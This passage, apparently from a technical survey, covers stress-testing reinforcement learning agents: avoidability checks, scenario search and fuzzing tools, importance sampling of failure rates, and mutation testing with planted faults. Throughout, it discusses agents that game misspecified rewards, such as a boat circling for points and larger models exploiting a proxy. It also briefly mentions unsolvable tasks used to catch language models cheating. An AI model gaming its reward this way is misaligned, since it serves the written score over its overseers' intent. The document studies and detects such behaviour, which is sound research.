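The planner's result is more reliable when it finds a safe sequence of actions than when it doesn't. If the simulator is deterministic, anyone can replay the sequence and confirm that success was possible. When the planner finds no safe sequence, one may still exist among those it didn't try.

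Flappy Bird shows how large this gap can be. In a comparison of two planners on 10,000 tasks, with a limit of half an hour per task, AIProbe's search solved 1,472, labelled 817 impossible and ran out of time on 7,711. Breadth-first search, which is slower but can rule out every alternative, solved 1,411 and labelled only 20 impossible. Each method left more than three quarters of the tasks unresolved, and exhaustive search confirmed few of the claims of impossibility. In Lava, both methods resolved every task and their counts were identical.

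A tester should therefore keep a third group for undecided tasks. In Flappy Bird, the unaltered agent failed 268 of the 1,375 tasks that the planner solved, or about 20 percent. Those are probably the easier tasks, so the rate may not hold for the rest. In Bipedal Walker, every task was undecided. The unaltered robot failed about 7,880 of its 10,000 tasks, and nobody knows how many of those failures another policy could have avoided.

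Even a valid plan can be an unfair standard for judging the agent. The planner can try an action in the simulator, see where it leads and back up, while the agent gets one attempt and knows only what it observes. A Lava agent that cannot detect lava might avoid it only by luck, however well it had learned. The plan then proves that the task is possible, but not that a policy limited to the agent's observations could do it reliably.

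#### Rewinding from a crash

An older approach is to take a failure and check whether a different driver could have avoided it. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro et al., 2020) applied this approach to a simulated car at an intersection. The car followed a hand-written driving program, and the cars around it followed 50 different policies trained by reinforcement learning. With 300 starting arrangements for each policy, there were 15,000 tests in each of two traffic scenes.

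After every collision, the researchers rewound the simulation by two seconds, based on human reaction times. They then searched 100 times for settings of the same driving program that would have avoided the crash. If none worked, they let a different, cautious policy drive the car. It sampled 30 actions at each moment and took the one with the lowest estimated risk of collision. In each rerun, the other cars reacted to the new situation instead of repeating their recorded movements.

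The tests produced 388 collisions. New settings would have prevented 177 of them, and only the cautious policy prevented another 116. Neither method prevented the remaining 95, some of which occurred because another car left its lane and drove at the test car. This breakdown also helps with repair, because the existing program can handle the situations where new settings prevent a crash, but it may be too limited for those where only the cautious policy does.

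In one avoidable crash, the car ahead stopped while turning a corner. The test car braked, then sped up again and hit it, because its program monitored too narrow an area in front. Widening that area should have prevented this crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could also change how the car drives in other situations. A fix that works in one rerun therefore still needs to be tested in other scenarios.

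The two-second limit affects what counts as avoidable. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the car needs exactly two seconds and 2 metres to stop under its hardest braking. A crash that was already inevitable at the two-second point might have been easy to avoid five seconds earlier, by approaching the intersection more slowly. The researchers kept the interval short because a longer one could change the whole course of the episode. That is reasonable for testing emergency reactions, but a tester interested in an agent's general caution should rewind further and report the interval along with the result. "Unavoidable" also means only that 100 searches and one cautious policy failed to avoid the crash, which is weaker evidence than an exhaustive search would give.

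### Impossible tasks in training

An impossible task distorts the score when it is used in a test, and it can damage the agent when it is used in training, because training adjusts the agent as though its actions had caused the failure.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this using 500 websites that a language model had generated for agents to practice on. The sites imitated shops, banks, clinics and the like. Many looked convincing but did not work properly, with links that led nowhere, prices that changed from page to page, and forms that had no submit button. The researchers searched for any sequence of clicks and entries, up to a fixed length, that would complete each task. They found one for only 48.6 percent of the tasks. After they had checked and repaired the sites automatically, the figure was 94.8 percent.

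Suppose an agent fills in a form correctly but finds no way to submit it. It never receives the reward for success, and it gets a small penalty for every step. The learning algorithm may then make the correct steps less likely, even on other sites where they would have worked, and training for longer adds more of the same misleading feedback.

Zhang and colleagues measured the harm by putting one type of defect at a time back into repaired sites and retraining the agent on each version. Wrong or placeholder content was the most common defect in the original sites, but it often did little damage. Defects that made tasks impossible were rarer and caused the largest drops in success. In a separate experiment, they repaired the sites without checking for impossible tasks. The share of tasks with a known solution fell from 94.8 to 75.6 percent, and the trained agent's success rate on new sites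 fell from 58.7 to 38.5 percent. Leaving out the check also let other defects through, so impossible tasks may not account for the whole drop.

Their search, like AIProbe's planner, can miss solutions that exist. On sites repaired by a rival method, it found solutions for 88.7 percent of the tasks, while people completed 89.2 percent. Unless the people attempted a different set of tasks, the search must have missed some solutions. Human attempts are therefore a useful second check, since a single success shows that a task judged impossible can be done.

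Impossible tasks also complicate the diagnosis. An agent trained on many of them will tend to have a low written return and perform poorly, which normally suggests insufficient training. But more practice on the same tasks is unlikely to help, and the reward may be sound. Before blaming the reward or the amount of training, a tester can run the planner on a sample of the training tasks as well as on the test scenarios. The exception is a task that the tester has made impossible on purpose, such as the unsolvable coding problems (described in a later section) that researchers use to see whether a language model will cheat.

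## Building and searching for scenarios

A tester with an oracle and a check on avoidability can judge any scenario, but still has to choose which ones to run. Handwritten scenarios work well when the tester already suspects a cause, while automated search helps when nobody yet knows where the agent fails.

### Scenarios written by hand

The simplest way to build a scenario is to take one that the agent has trained on, change one thing, and run both versions with the same seed. If two things change at once, the tester can't tell which one affected the agent's behaviour. Before the run, the tester should write down what each explanation, misspecified reward or insufficient training, predicts. If the reward is misspecified, a well-trained agent should go wherever the written reward is highest. An under-trained agent should do well in situations it has practised and badly elsewhere.

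| Change | Prediction if the reward is wrong | Prediction if training was insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a feature that the written reward ignores, such as whether the shortest route pushes a box into a corner | The agent takes the shortest route anyway. Its written return stays high while its performance measure falls. | The agent struggles with the new layout whether or not the box gets stuck. Both scores fall. |
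| Remove a shortcut, such as the targets in the CoastRunners lagoon | The boat goes for the next-best source of reward, which may mean finishing the race. | The boat still doesn't finish, because it never learned how. |
| Move the goal | The agent misses the goal and still earns a high written return, because the reward pays for something else. | The agent heads for the old location or gets lost, and its written return falls. |
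| Lengthen the task | The agent changes its behaviour at the length where the written reward starts to favour something else. | Failures become more common as the task grows beyond the lengths practised. |
| Start from a rare state | Failures depend on what the reward makes worthwhile from that state, however common the state is. | Failures concentrate in states that the agent seldom met in training. |

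Lengthening the task can let a tester predict exactly when a misspecified reward will change a perfect learner's behavior. In the earlier boat race, the prize at the finish line was 50 and circling was worth 10. Finishing in n steps is worth 50 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 10.3 on a 16-step course and 9.3 on a 17-step course. A perfect learner would therefore race on the shorter course and circle on the longer one, while there is no reason to expect an under-trained boat to switch at that point. A tester who tried only courses of 16 steps or fewer would miss the fault in the reward.

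If the boat finishes the race once the lagoon's targets are gone, it can evidently finish, and the reward probably caused the circling. If it keeps circling over empty water, the cause could be either the reward or insufficient training, because a boat that found the lagoon early in training may never have learned to do anything else. It is also ambiguous when an agent heads for the goal's old location, since goal misgeneralization can produce the same behaviour.

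### Spreading the tests and starting with the hardest

A tester with no particular suspicion can sample scenarios at random, but random samples leave gaps. Space-filling methods place each new test far from the earlier ones. AIProbe's use of equal intervals is a simple version of this approach.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes *Prior Random Testing*, which combines even spacing with a guess about which tasks are hardest. Suppose a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, at 0.5, is 0.2 from the nearest test. The end of the range, at 1, is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next test goes near 1 and the one after that near 0.5. When there are several settings, the method picks the one with the largest gap relative to its range and chooses a value for it. It then keeps only the earlier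 tests with similar values of that setting and repeats the process for the remaining settings.

This rule tries the extremes first. That suits the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, where the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and the pole tilted and moving fast. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the hardest start is at rest near the middle of the range. The tester therefore remaps the scale to try that region first.

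The method was tried on agents that failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. On Cart Pole, it found its first failure after an average of 63 tests, compared with 492 for random sampling. The averages were 70 and 533 on the spacecraft simulator Lunar Lander, 444 and 2,177 on Mountain Car, and 525 and 1,261 on a simulated humanoid. The benefit was reduced on Mountain Car because the failures lay somewhat to one side of the predicted spot.

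Searching for harder scenarios works better for finding insufficient training than for finding a bad reward. The CoastRunners boat circled in a lagoon on an ordinary course, and a harder course might have hidden the reward problem by keeping the boat out of the lagoon.

### Searching for dangerous moments

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) found dangerous situations in Super Mario Bros. without having to guess where they were. In this game, Mario runs to the right and jumps over pits and enemies. Their method begins with a depth-first search that does not use the trained agent. The search tries one action after another, and when Mario dies, it backs up and tries a different one. The first run to reach the end of the level becomes the reference run.

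Boundary states are the points on this run where the search had to back up. A wrong action there can lead to a position with no escape, but a way through still exists. If the game can respond to an action in several ways, the search has to repeat the action. It needs log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.1) ≈ 22 repetitions to have a 90 percent chance of seeing a response that occurs one time in ten.

To test an agent, the researchers replayed the reference run up to a boundary state and let the agent play the next 40 steps. The agent with the largest set of moves died in about 38 percent of these tests. An agent that could only run and jump to the right died in 10 percent. Starting a few steps before or after the boundary revealed deaths where the first tests had found none. The early boundary states, which had been explored the most, caused the fewest problems, as expected if the failures came from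 insufficient training.

The second half of the method uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique that changes inputs at random and keeps the promising inputs. Here the input is the reference run's list of button presses. In each of 50 generations, the program made 50 new lists by inserting, removing, changing or appending presses, or by joining parts of two lists. It favoured lists that reached new states and earned high reward, and saved the best list from each generation. The researchers then played the first part of a saved list, handed control to the agent, and compared the agent's total reward with what the list itself would have earned.

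Comparing the agent with mutated lists of button presses helps with diagnosis because the lists provide a best known return. If a list scores higher than the agent under the written reward, the agent hasn't optimised that reward. After 20,000 training episodes, no agent came close to the lists' returns. After 80,000, only the run-and-jump agent beat them from early positions, and an agent that could also move left had hardly improved.

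Tappler and colleagues also suspect that the reward was misspecified. The agent with the most moves still died often after long training, perhaps because the penalty for losing a life was too small. But across all agents and stages of training, higher reward tended to go with fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.7), so the evidence that the reward was misspecified is weak.

### Evolving episodes and starting states

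*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that evolves whole episodes. Its genetic algorithm starts with records from the agent's training, then combines and alters them. A machine-learning model estimates which of the new episodes contain a failure, and the search favours those. The new episodes are only lists of states and actions, so the tester still has to check that the agent would really behave that way.

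To make episodes easier to compare, STARLA groups states in which the agent expects similar returns. It divides the agent's estimated value for each action by a constant d, rounds up, and groups states that have the same results for every action. With d = 5, for instance, a state with action values of 12.1 and 7.4 and a state with values of 13.8 and 9.9 both get the numbers 3 and 2, so they go in the same group. Because the groups depend on the agent's own estimates, STARLA may group a safe state with a dangerous one if the agent is under-trained. On Cart Pole and Mountain Car, STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of episodes.

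MDPFuzz, introduced in 2022, mutates starting states instead. It first runs a pool of random starts and measures how much the return from each one changes after a small nudge. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those where a nudge made a large difference.
2. Mutate it and run the agent.
3. If the agent crashes, record a failure.
4. Otherwise, add the new start to the pool if it produced a lower return than its parent or an unfamiliar sequence of states.

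The check for unfamiliar sequences, called coverage guidance, was the method's main novelty. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that it did not help. In the original code for one task, the pool filled up with episodes' final states instead of their starting states. In another, about 20 percent of the mutations changed nothing. After rewriting the program, they gave each version 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The version without coverage guidance always found at least as many failures, with 175 percent more on the aircraft task ACAS Xu and 33 percent more on the driving simulator CARLA. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

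#### How the methods rank

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods with random testing, using an updated version of MDPFuzz. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same scenario. The table gives the average number of unique crashes, with ranks from their statistical comparison across all three tasks.

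| Rank | Method | How it chooses tests | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MDPFuzz | Mutates starts where small changes matter | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| 2= | Random testing | Samples without guidance | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| 2= | QDFuzz | Collects varied behaviours with low reward | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| 4 | G-Model | Generates starts with a diffusion model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
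| 5 | CureFuzz | Seeks outcomes that a second model predicts badly | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| 6 | SeqDivFuzz | Cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Differences in speed explain much of the ranking. On Bipedal Walker, random testing completed about 445,000 tests in 12 hours and SeqDivFuzz about 7,400. CARLA tests take so long that every method completed only about 2,000, and QDFuzz ranked above random testing on that task. The CARLA results varied widely between runs, so the order there is uncertain. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every Bipedal Walker run, the same as the number of starts it was given, so a limit in the tool may have capped its count.

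The ranking of search methods depends on the measure used. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests on average to find a first failure on Cart Pole, nearly five times as many as random sampling. Every successful Cart Pole run earns the same reward of 500, so the search cannot use lower returns to move towards a failure. On that study's version of Mountain Car, scenarios with low reward surrounded the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. Random testing or simple mutation can work for a tester with a fast simulator and plenty of time, but a tester who can run only a few dozen tests needs better predictions of which scenarios will fail.

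### Predicting failures before running them

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how to learn to predict failures even when they are extremely rare. After about 300,000 training episodes, their typical humanoid agent, which had to stand without falling, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. No practical number of tests would have produced enough failures to learn from. But earlier versions of the agent had fallen more often, and the training log recorded their starting positions. The researchers trained a network on this log to predict failure from the starting position and the stage of training.

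One method searches for a failure in the finished agent by drawing a batch of random starts, running the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the agent falls. This took 33 episodes in the median case, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated car, the figures were 5 and 1,000. The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training has removed the old weaknesses and created a new one, the log from those earlier versions will not show it.

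*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes INDAGO, which added a search to this approach. INDAGO uses a surrogate, a model that stands in for the simulator and takes less compute, to predict whether a configuration will cause a failure. The search then alters configurations to raise the predicted likelihood of failure. INDAGO found between 3 and 24 failures on average, depending on its settings, while picking the riskiest of a random sample found 6. With poor settings, the search can therefore find fewer failures than the simpler method.

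Both tools predict the outcome directly from the configuration. *DreamTest* uses a world model, a network that learns to predict how an episode unfolds step by step. The model generates several episodes for each configuration, including the agent's actions, and estimates at every step how likely the episode is to end there and how likely that ending is to be a failure. Suppose a generated drive has a 30 percent chance of ending on a bend, where failure is 90 percent likely, and a 70 percent chance of ending later, where failure is 10 percent likely. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The search averages each configuration's scores and runs the riskiest configurations in the real simulator.

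*DreamTest* also corrects two problems in earlier evaluations. One is that the labels in a training log become outdated because the agent continues to learn after failing. When the researchers reran 4,547 parking scenarios with the final agent, 71 recorded failures, more than half of the total, had become successes, and 20 successes had become failures. The failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 percent.

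The other problem is that many searches start from recorded failures and may return the same ones. In one set of driving tests, an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed scenarios produced failures, but 33 of those failures were exact copies of old ones. In 50 tests on parking, the best version of DreamTest found 14.5 new failures, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method. It found 21.5 compared with 17.6 on the humanoid, and 12.2 compared with 6.8 on driving, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one new failure on parking and fewer than one on driving.

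### Looking for different failures

For diagnosis, ten different crashes are more useful than a hundred nearly identical ones, which may share one cause. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path differs, so the thousands of crashes in their table do not represent thousands of faults. When they grouped the crashes by behaviour, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes on CARLA fell into only 2 groups, while random testing's 157 fell into about 6. Different methods also tended to find crashes from different starting states, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

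Grouping failures can suggest where their causes differ. In the Bipedal Walker examples that Kang and colleagues examined, one group of falls began with unsteady support at low speed and ended with the robot falling forwards. In another group, the robot leaned back and failed to recover. A tester should diagnose at least one failure from each group, since fixing one problem may not fix the other. The number of groups is partly a choice, so *DreamTest* repeated its comparison with every number from 2 to 40 to check that the result did not depend on it.

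Some methods search for variety directly. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each run by a few features of the agent's behaviour, such as where a spacecraft lands and how fast it is moving. These features define a grid, and the search aims to fill every cell, keeping the lowest-return scenario in each. INDAGO-Nexus, by Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2026), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, looks for scenarios that are both likely to fail and unlike the others. It keeps those that no other scenario beats on both counts. *The Pursuit of Diversity* reports that, over 50 runs, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 unique failures on parking, compared with INDAGO's 5, and 5.5 on driving, compared with 3.

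#### Scenarios that work for more than one agent

Scenarios found by a search tailored to one agent may be useless for the next, which matters for diagnosis because the tester will want to rerun them after a repair. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) runs each candidate scenario with several different policies and scores its difficulty as the share that fail. If four out of five policies fail, the scenario scores 0.8. If all five fail, it scores 0 and is discarded, since it may be impossible. The method then keeps the hardest scenario for each kind of behaviour.

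This filter can discard exactly the scenarios that would expose a bad reward. If all five policies learned from the same misspecified reward, they may all fail a scenario for that reason, which makes it look impossible. The second-policy check in the fuzzing comparison has the same weakness if both policies share a reward. At least one judge should therefore be a planner, a person or a policy not trained on that reward.

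### When low reward is the wrong thing to search for

Many of these methods use low reward as a sign that the agent is close to failing. MDPFuzz keeps mutated starting states that lower the return, and the grid method of Mazouni and colleagues keeps the scenario with the lowest return in each cell. This makes sense if the reward is sound, but an agent that is hacking its reward scores high while it fails.

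In the 5-by-5 grid with a pit reward of +20, for example, walking into the nearest pit earns a higher written return than walking to the goal. A search for low written return would therefore rank the walk to the goal as closer to failure and move away from falls into the pit. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that earns more for arriving sooner. The car can raise its reward by ignoring stop signs, so the researchers search for unsafe states instead of low returns.

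The oracle can have the same blind spot. A fuzzer that records only crashes will not flag a boat that circles safely and endlessly. A tester can look for reward hacking by searching for scenarios with a high written return but a poor score on the performance measure, treating the two scores as separate objectives, much as INDAGO-Nexus treats risk and variety. To look for insufficient training, the tester can search for scenarios where the written return falls far below the best known return. This comparison is needed because some scenarios offer little reward to any agent.

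### Estimating how often an agent fails

The share of tests that fail depends on the search method. For the same Bipedal Walker agent, Kang and colleagues recorded crashes in 1.8 percent of random tests, 3.3 percent of MDPFuzz tests and 5.6 percent of QDFuzz tests. These figures indicate the failure rate in deployment only if the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet there. MDPFuzz and QDFuzz are guided toward dangerous situations, and even random tests may be drawn from the wrong range.

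Estimating the rate of a rare failure by random sampling takes a lot of tests. Suppose a delivery robot starts 1 percent of its trips on a wet floor, fails 10 percent of those trips, and never fails on a dry floor. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. In 1,000 random trips, the tester expects one failure, but there is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing none, in which case the tester could wrongly conclude that the robot is safe.

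Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often and corrects for this afterwards. Each failure gets a weight W = p/q, where p is how often the situation occurs in real use and q is how often it occurs in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of tests.

If the tester runs 500 wet trips and 500 dry ones, about 50 of the wet trips will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001, which is correct. The typical error is about 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for random sampling. Random sampling would need about 53,000 trips to match this precision.

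A failed dry trip would have a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so a single one would roughly triple the estimate. A tester who runs only wet trips would never discover dry failures. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when the tester samples each situation in proportion to its real frequency multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If dry trips fail 0.01 percent of the time, this rule gives about a quarter of the tests to wet trips.

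Nobody knows the failure probabilities in advance, so Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor's estimates instead. They needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, while random sampling needed 510,000. For the car, they needed 750 episodes, while random sampling needed 11,000.

This correction works only if the tester knows how likely the method was to choose each scenario. A genetic algorithm or a fuzzer that builds each test from earlier results usually doesn't provide that probability, so the failures it finds are useful for diagnosis but can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The tester also has to know how common each situation is in real use. If the delivery robot moves to a building where 5 percent of trips start on a wet floor, its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, even though its policy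 hasn't changed.

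## Checking the scenarios with planted faults

An agent may pass every scenario in a stress test because the scenarios were too easy. A tester can check this by running the same scenarios on agents trained with a known fault and seeing whether the results differ.

Planting faults to check tests is called mutation testing, and programmers have used it on ordinary software since the 1970s. They put a small error into a copy of a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign, and rerun the tests. The faulty copy is called a mutant, and tests that expose the error "kill" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants the tests kill. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this score is a useful guide to how well tests find real faults in ordinary software.

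A difference between one sound agent and one mutant may come from their random seeds, so µPRL, the tool by Thomas and colleagues, trains many of each and compares them statistically.

### From one pair of agents to a mutation score

µPRL has eight mutation operators, each of which plants one type of fault. One cuts the training short. Others change the discount factor, say, or the amount of exploration. For each combination of environment and learning algorithm, Thomas and colleagues trained 10 sound agents with 10 different seeds. For each operator they then drew five settings (five shorter training lengths, for instance) and trained 10 mutants at every setting, reusing the same seeds. A sound agent and its mutant therefore practise on the same sequence of starting states, or on the first part of it if the mutant trains for less time.

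All this retraining takes a lot of computation. Damaging an already trained network takes far less, but *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) points out that mutants made this way are less sensitive to differences in test quality.

Both agents in a pair run the scenarios, and the tester counts successes and failures. Here are some invented counts for 50 scenarios:

| | Successes | Failures |
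|---|---|---|
| Sound agent | 48 | 2 |
| Mutant | 40 | 10 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the 12 failures had fallen at random among the 100 runs. Here it is about 0.028, which is below µPRL's threshold of 0.05, so the scenarios kill this mutant. With 9 failures instead of 10, the probability would be 0.051 and the mutant would survive. A set of 50 scenarios can thus miss a fault that raises the failure rate from 4 to 18 percent.

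µPRL sets aside every pair in which the sound agent failed more often than its mutant. The killing rate for a setting is

K_R = killed pairs / (n − w)

where n is the number of pairs and w is the number set aside. If 2 of the 10 pairs drop out and the scenarios kill 5 of the other 8 mutants, the rate is 0.625. A rate of 0.5 or more counts as a kill for the setting as a whole. The rule is a little generous, since pairs in which the fault did no harm vanish from the calculation. If the mutant did better in eight pairs out of ten, one kill in the remaining two would be enough.

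To remove mutants that are useless for judging scenarios, µPRL replays each mutant and its sound partner on the starting states from training. If those states don't kill the mutants at a given setting, the setting is "likely-equivalent", meaning the planted change probably made no practical difference. If the mutants fail in more than 90 percent of the training states that their sound partners handle, the fault is trivial, because almost any scenario would reveal it. For each operator, Thomas and colleagues kept the remaining setting closest to the original value. The mutation score (MS) is the average killing rate across the operators.

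To check that the mutants can tell a good scenario set from a bad one, µPRL compares the scores of a strong set and a weak one:

Sensitivity = (MS_strong − MS_weak) / MS_strong

Sensitivity is zero if the weak set scores higher.

### What the weak and strong scenarios caught

For the weak set, Thomas and colleagues generated 200 random scenarios and kept the 50 in which the sound agent stayed furthest from failing. For the strong set, they trained a network to predict failures from the training record, as in the methods described earlier, and picked 100 scenarios, each the riskiest of 500 random candidates. The table shows the mutation scores for all the planted faults together and for short training alone. The abbreviations stand for learning algorithms.

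| Environment | All faults: weak set | All faults: strong set | Average sensitivity | Short training: weak set | Short training: strong set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Cart Pole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
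| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

On Cart Pole, the two sets scored almost the same. In the other environments, the weak set never detected that a mutant had trained for too short a time. A tester using such a set could give a failing agent much more training, see no change in its results and wrongly rule out insufficient training.

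The strong set did better, but it also missed short training on the humanoid with TQC, even though the training states had revealed a difference there. Perhaps the training states revealed it only because there were many more of them.

High sensitivity means that the planted faults separate the weak set from the strong set, but both sets may still catch few faults. On the humanoid with SAC, the weak set caught none and the strong set caught 17 percent, so the sensitivity is (0.17 − 0) / 0.17 = 1. To judge whether a set is good enough to use, a tester has to look at its mutation score.

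The experiment also favours the strong set in two ways. First, the strong set has twice as many scenarios, which makes a significant result easier to reach. For example, 2 failures against 9 in 50 runs narrowly misses the significance threshold, while 4 against 18 in 100 runs passes it easily. Second, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate failure predictor for each mutant, so they knew which fault they were looking for. A tester who doesn't know the fault should expect a lower score.

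### What counts as a kill

The outcome depends heavily on how the tester defines a kill. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, present RLMutation, an earlier tool with 11 types of fault. They trained 20 sound agents and 20 of each mutant, then applied three definitions to the same agents. These are the results for 12 mutants trained on Cart Pole with the algorithm A2C:

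| Definition of a kill | Mutants killed |
|---|---|
| The mutant earns less than 90 percent of its sound partner's reward in at least 80 percent of pairs | 7 |
| The rewards of the two groups differ significantly | 10 |
| Sound and mutant groups differ from each other significantly more than sound groups differ among themselves | 12 |

The last definition uses the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions of reward to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It detects faults that ruin only a few of the 20 agents, which the other two definitions can miss. But the distance doesn't show which group performed better, so a mutant that outperforms the sound agents could also count as killed. µPRL's pass-or-fail counts are better for diagnosis if the tester has a sound oracle.

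Tambon and colleagues also varied the physics of the test environments. One Lunar Lander mutant had a different activation function in its neural network. Environments with weaker-than-normal gravity killed it, but those with stronger gravity did not. A tester can use results like this as a hint about where to add scenarios.

When Thomas and colleagues ran their weak and strong sets on RLMutation's mutants, the weak set scored between 0.83 and 1.00, and sensitivity never exceeded 0.04. A tester who relied on those mutants would have thought the weak set was excellent. But on Lunar Lander with PPO, a weak set caught only 8 percent of µPRL's mutants. The two tools define a kill differently, so the planted faults may not explain the whole difference.

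Planted faults are useful only as far as they resemble real ones, and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically checked this resemblance for neural networks. *TensorMutation* (2026) reports a comparison in which mutants modelled on real faults behaved more like real faults than mutants made by altering a trained network. That supports µPRL's approach, though the comparison covered deep learning in general, not reinforcement learning specifically.

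### Planting a fault in the reward

Nearly all of this evidence concerns faults in training. Thomas and colleagues proposed operators to make the reward sparse and to change its scale, but implemented neither because both need custom code for each environment. Even a sparse reward can describe the right objective. Their list of real faults includes "Suboptimal reward function", but no operator corresponds to it. The closest operator they tested changes the discount factor, which can alter which policy is best. RLMutation adds random noise to the reward, but noise that averages zero does not change the best policy. A high mutation score from either tool is therefore weak evidence that a scenario set can expose a wrong objective.

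Newer tools for language-model agents still don't plant faults in the training reward. *AgentAssay* (2026) plants faults in prompts, tools, models and context, and *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* plants them in the code that connects the agents.

A tester can plant a reward fault by hand. The simulated drivers in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) earn 1 for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for each collision and each time they leave the road. An episode continues after a collision. To plant the fault, the tester deletes the collision penalty and trains agents on the faulty reward, called mutants, with the same seeds as the sound agents.

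The scenarios then have to include situations in which the deletion changes the best policy. Suppose a slow car blocks the road and γ is 0.99. Pushing past it causes a collision on step 30 and reaches the goal on step 60, while waiting reaches the goal on step 100. Without the penalty, pushing past is worth 0.99⁵⁹ = 0.55 and waiting is worth 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.37, so a perfect learner collides. With the penalty, pushing past is worth 0.55 − 0.75 × 0.99²⁹ = −0.01, so a perfect learner waits. On an empty road the two rewards are identical, so scenarios with only empty roads can't reveal the fault.

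The tester scores both groups on collisions, which the altered reward ignores. The scenarios can detect the fault if, in most pairs, the mutant collides significantly more often than its sound partner while earning close to the best known return under its own altered reward. Without the second condition, the mutant might simply be a bad driver. A third group, trained with the full reward but for too few steps, would also be useful because a mutation score shows only that the scenarios separate sound agents from faulty ones. In the AIProbe experiment, the Lava agents had identical error counts despite having different faults. If the under-trained drivers also collide often but earn a low return under their own reward, the scenarios can separate the two causes.

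An experiment in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) suggests that ordinary tests can easily miss a deleted penalty. The researchers retrained three driving systems without the collision penalty and tested each on 10 routes with three seeds. Average collisions per drive fell from 0.60 to 0.53 in one system, rose from 0.10 to 0.13 in another and stayed at 0.20 in the third. Thirty drives per system are too few to detect anything but a large change. The deletion may also have done little harm, because hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, so the agent still lost its future reward. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle did not end the episode, and by the end of training between 27 and 34 percent of episodes included such a collision. But the researchers measured these collisions only in systems trained without the penalty, so we can't tell whether deleting it made them more common.

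µPRL's replay step would help to separate these explanations. If agents trained with and without the penalty also behave alike on the training streets, the fault is likely-equivalent and the tester should plant a stronger one. If they differ there, the test routes are too easy or too few.

Harmless reward faults are common enough to make this check worthwhile. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators. They gave some terms the wrong weight, replaced some measures with related ones, and in one case measured traffic speed only near a junction. Only five of the nine lowered the true reward. The damage could also depend on the agent's capability. When average speed replaced commute time in the reward for a traffic simulator, small networks still merged their car onto the motorway, but larger ones kept it waiting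 on the slip road so that the other cars never had to slow down. A tester who plants a fault like this in a weak agent's reward may see no effect and wrongly blame the scenarios.

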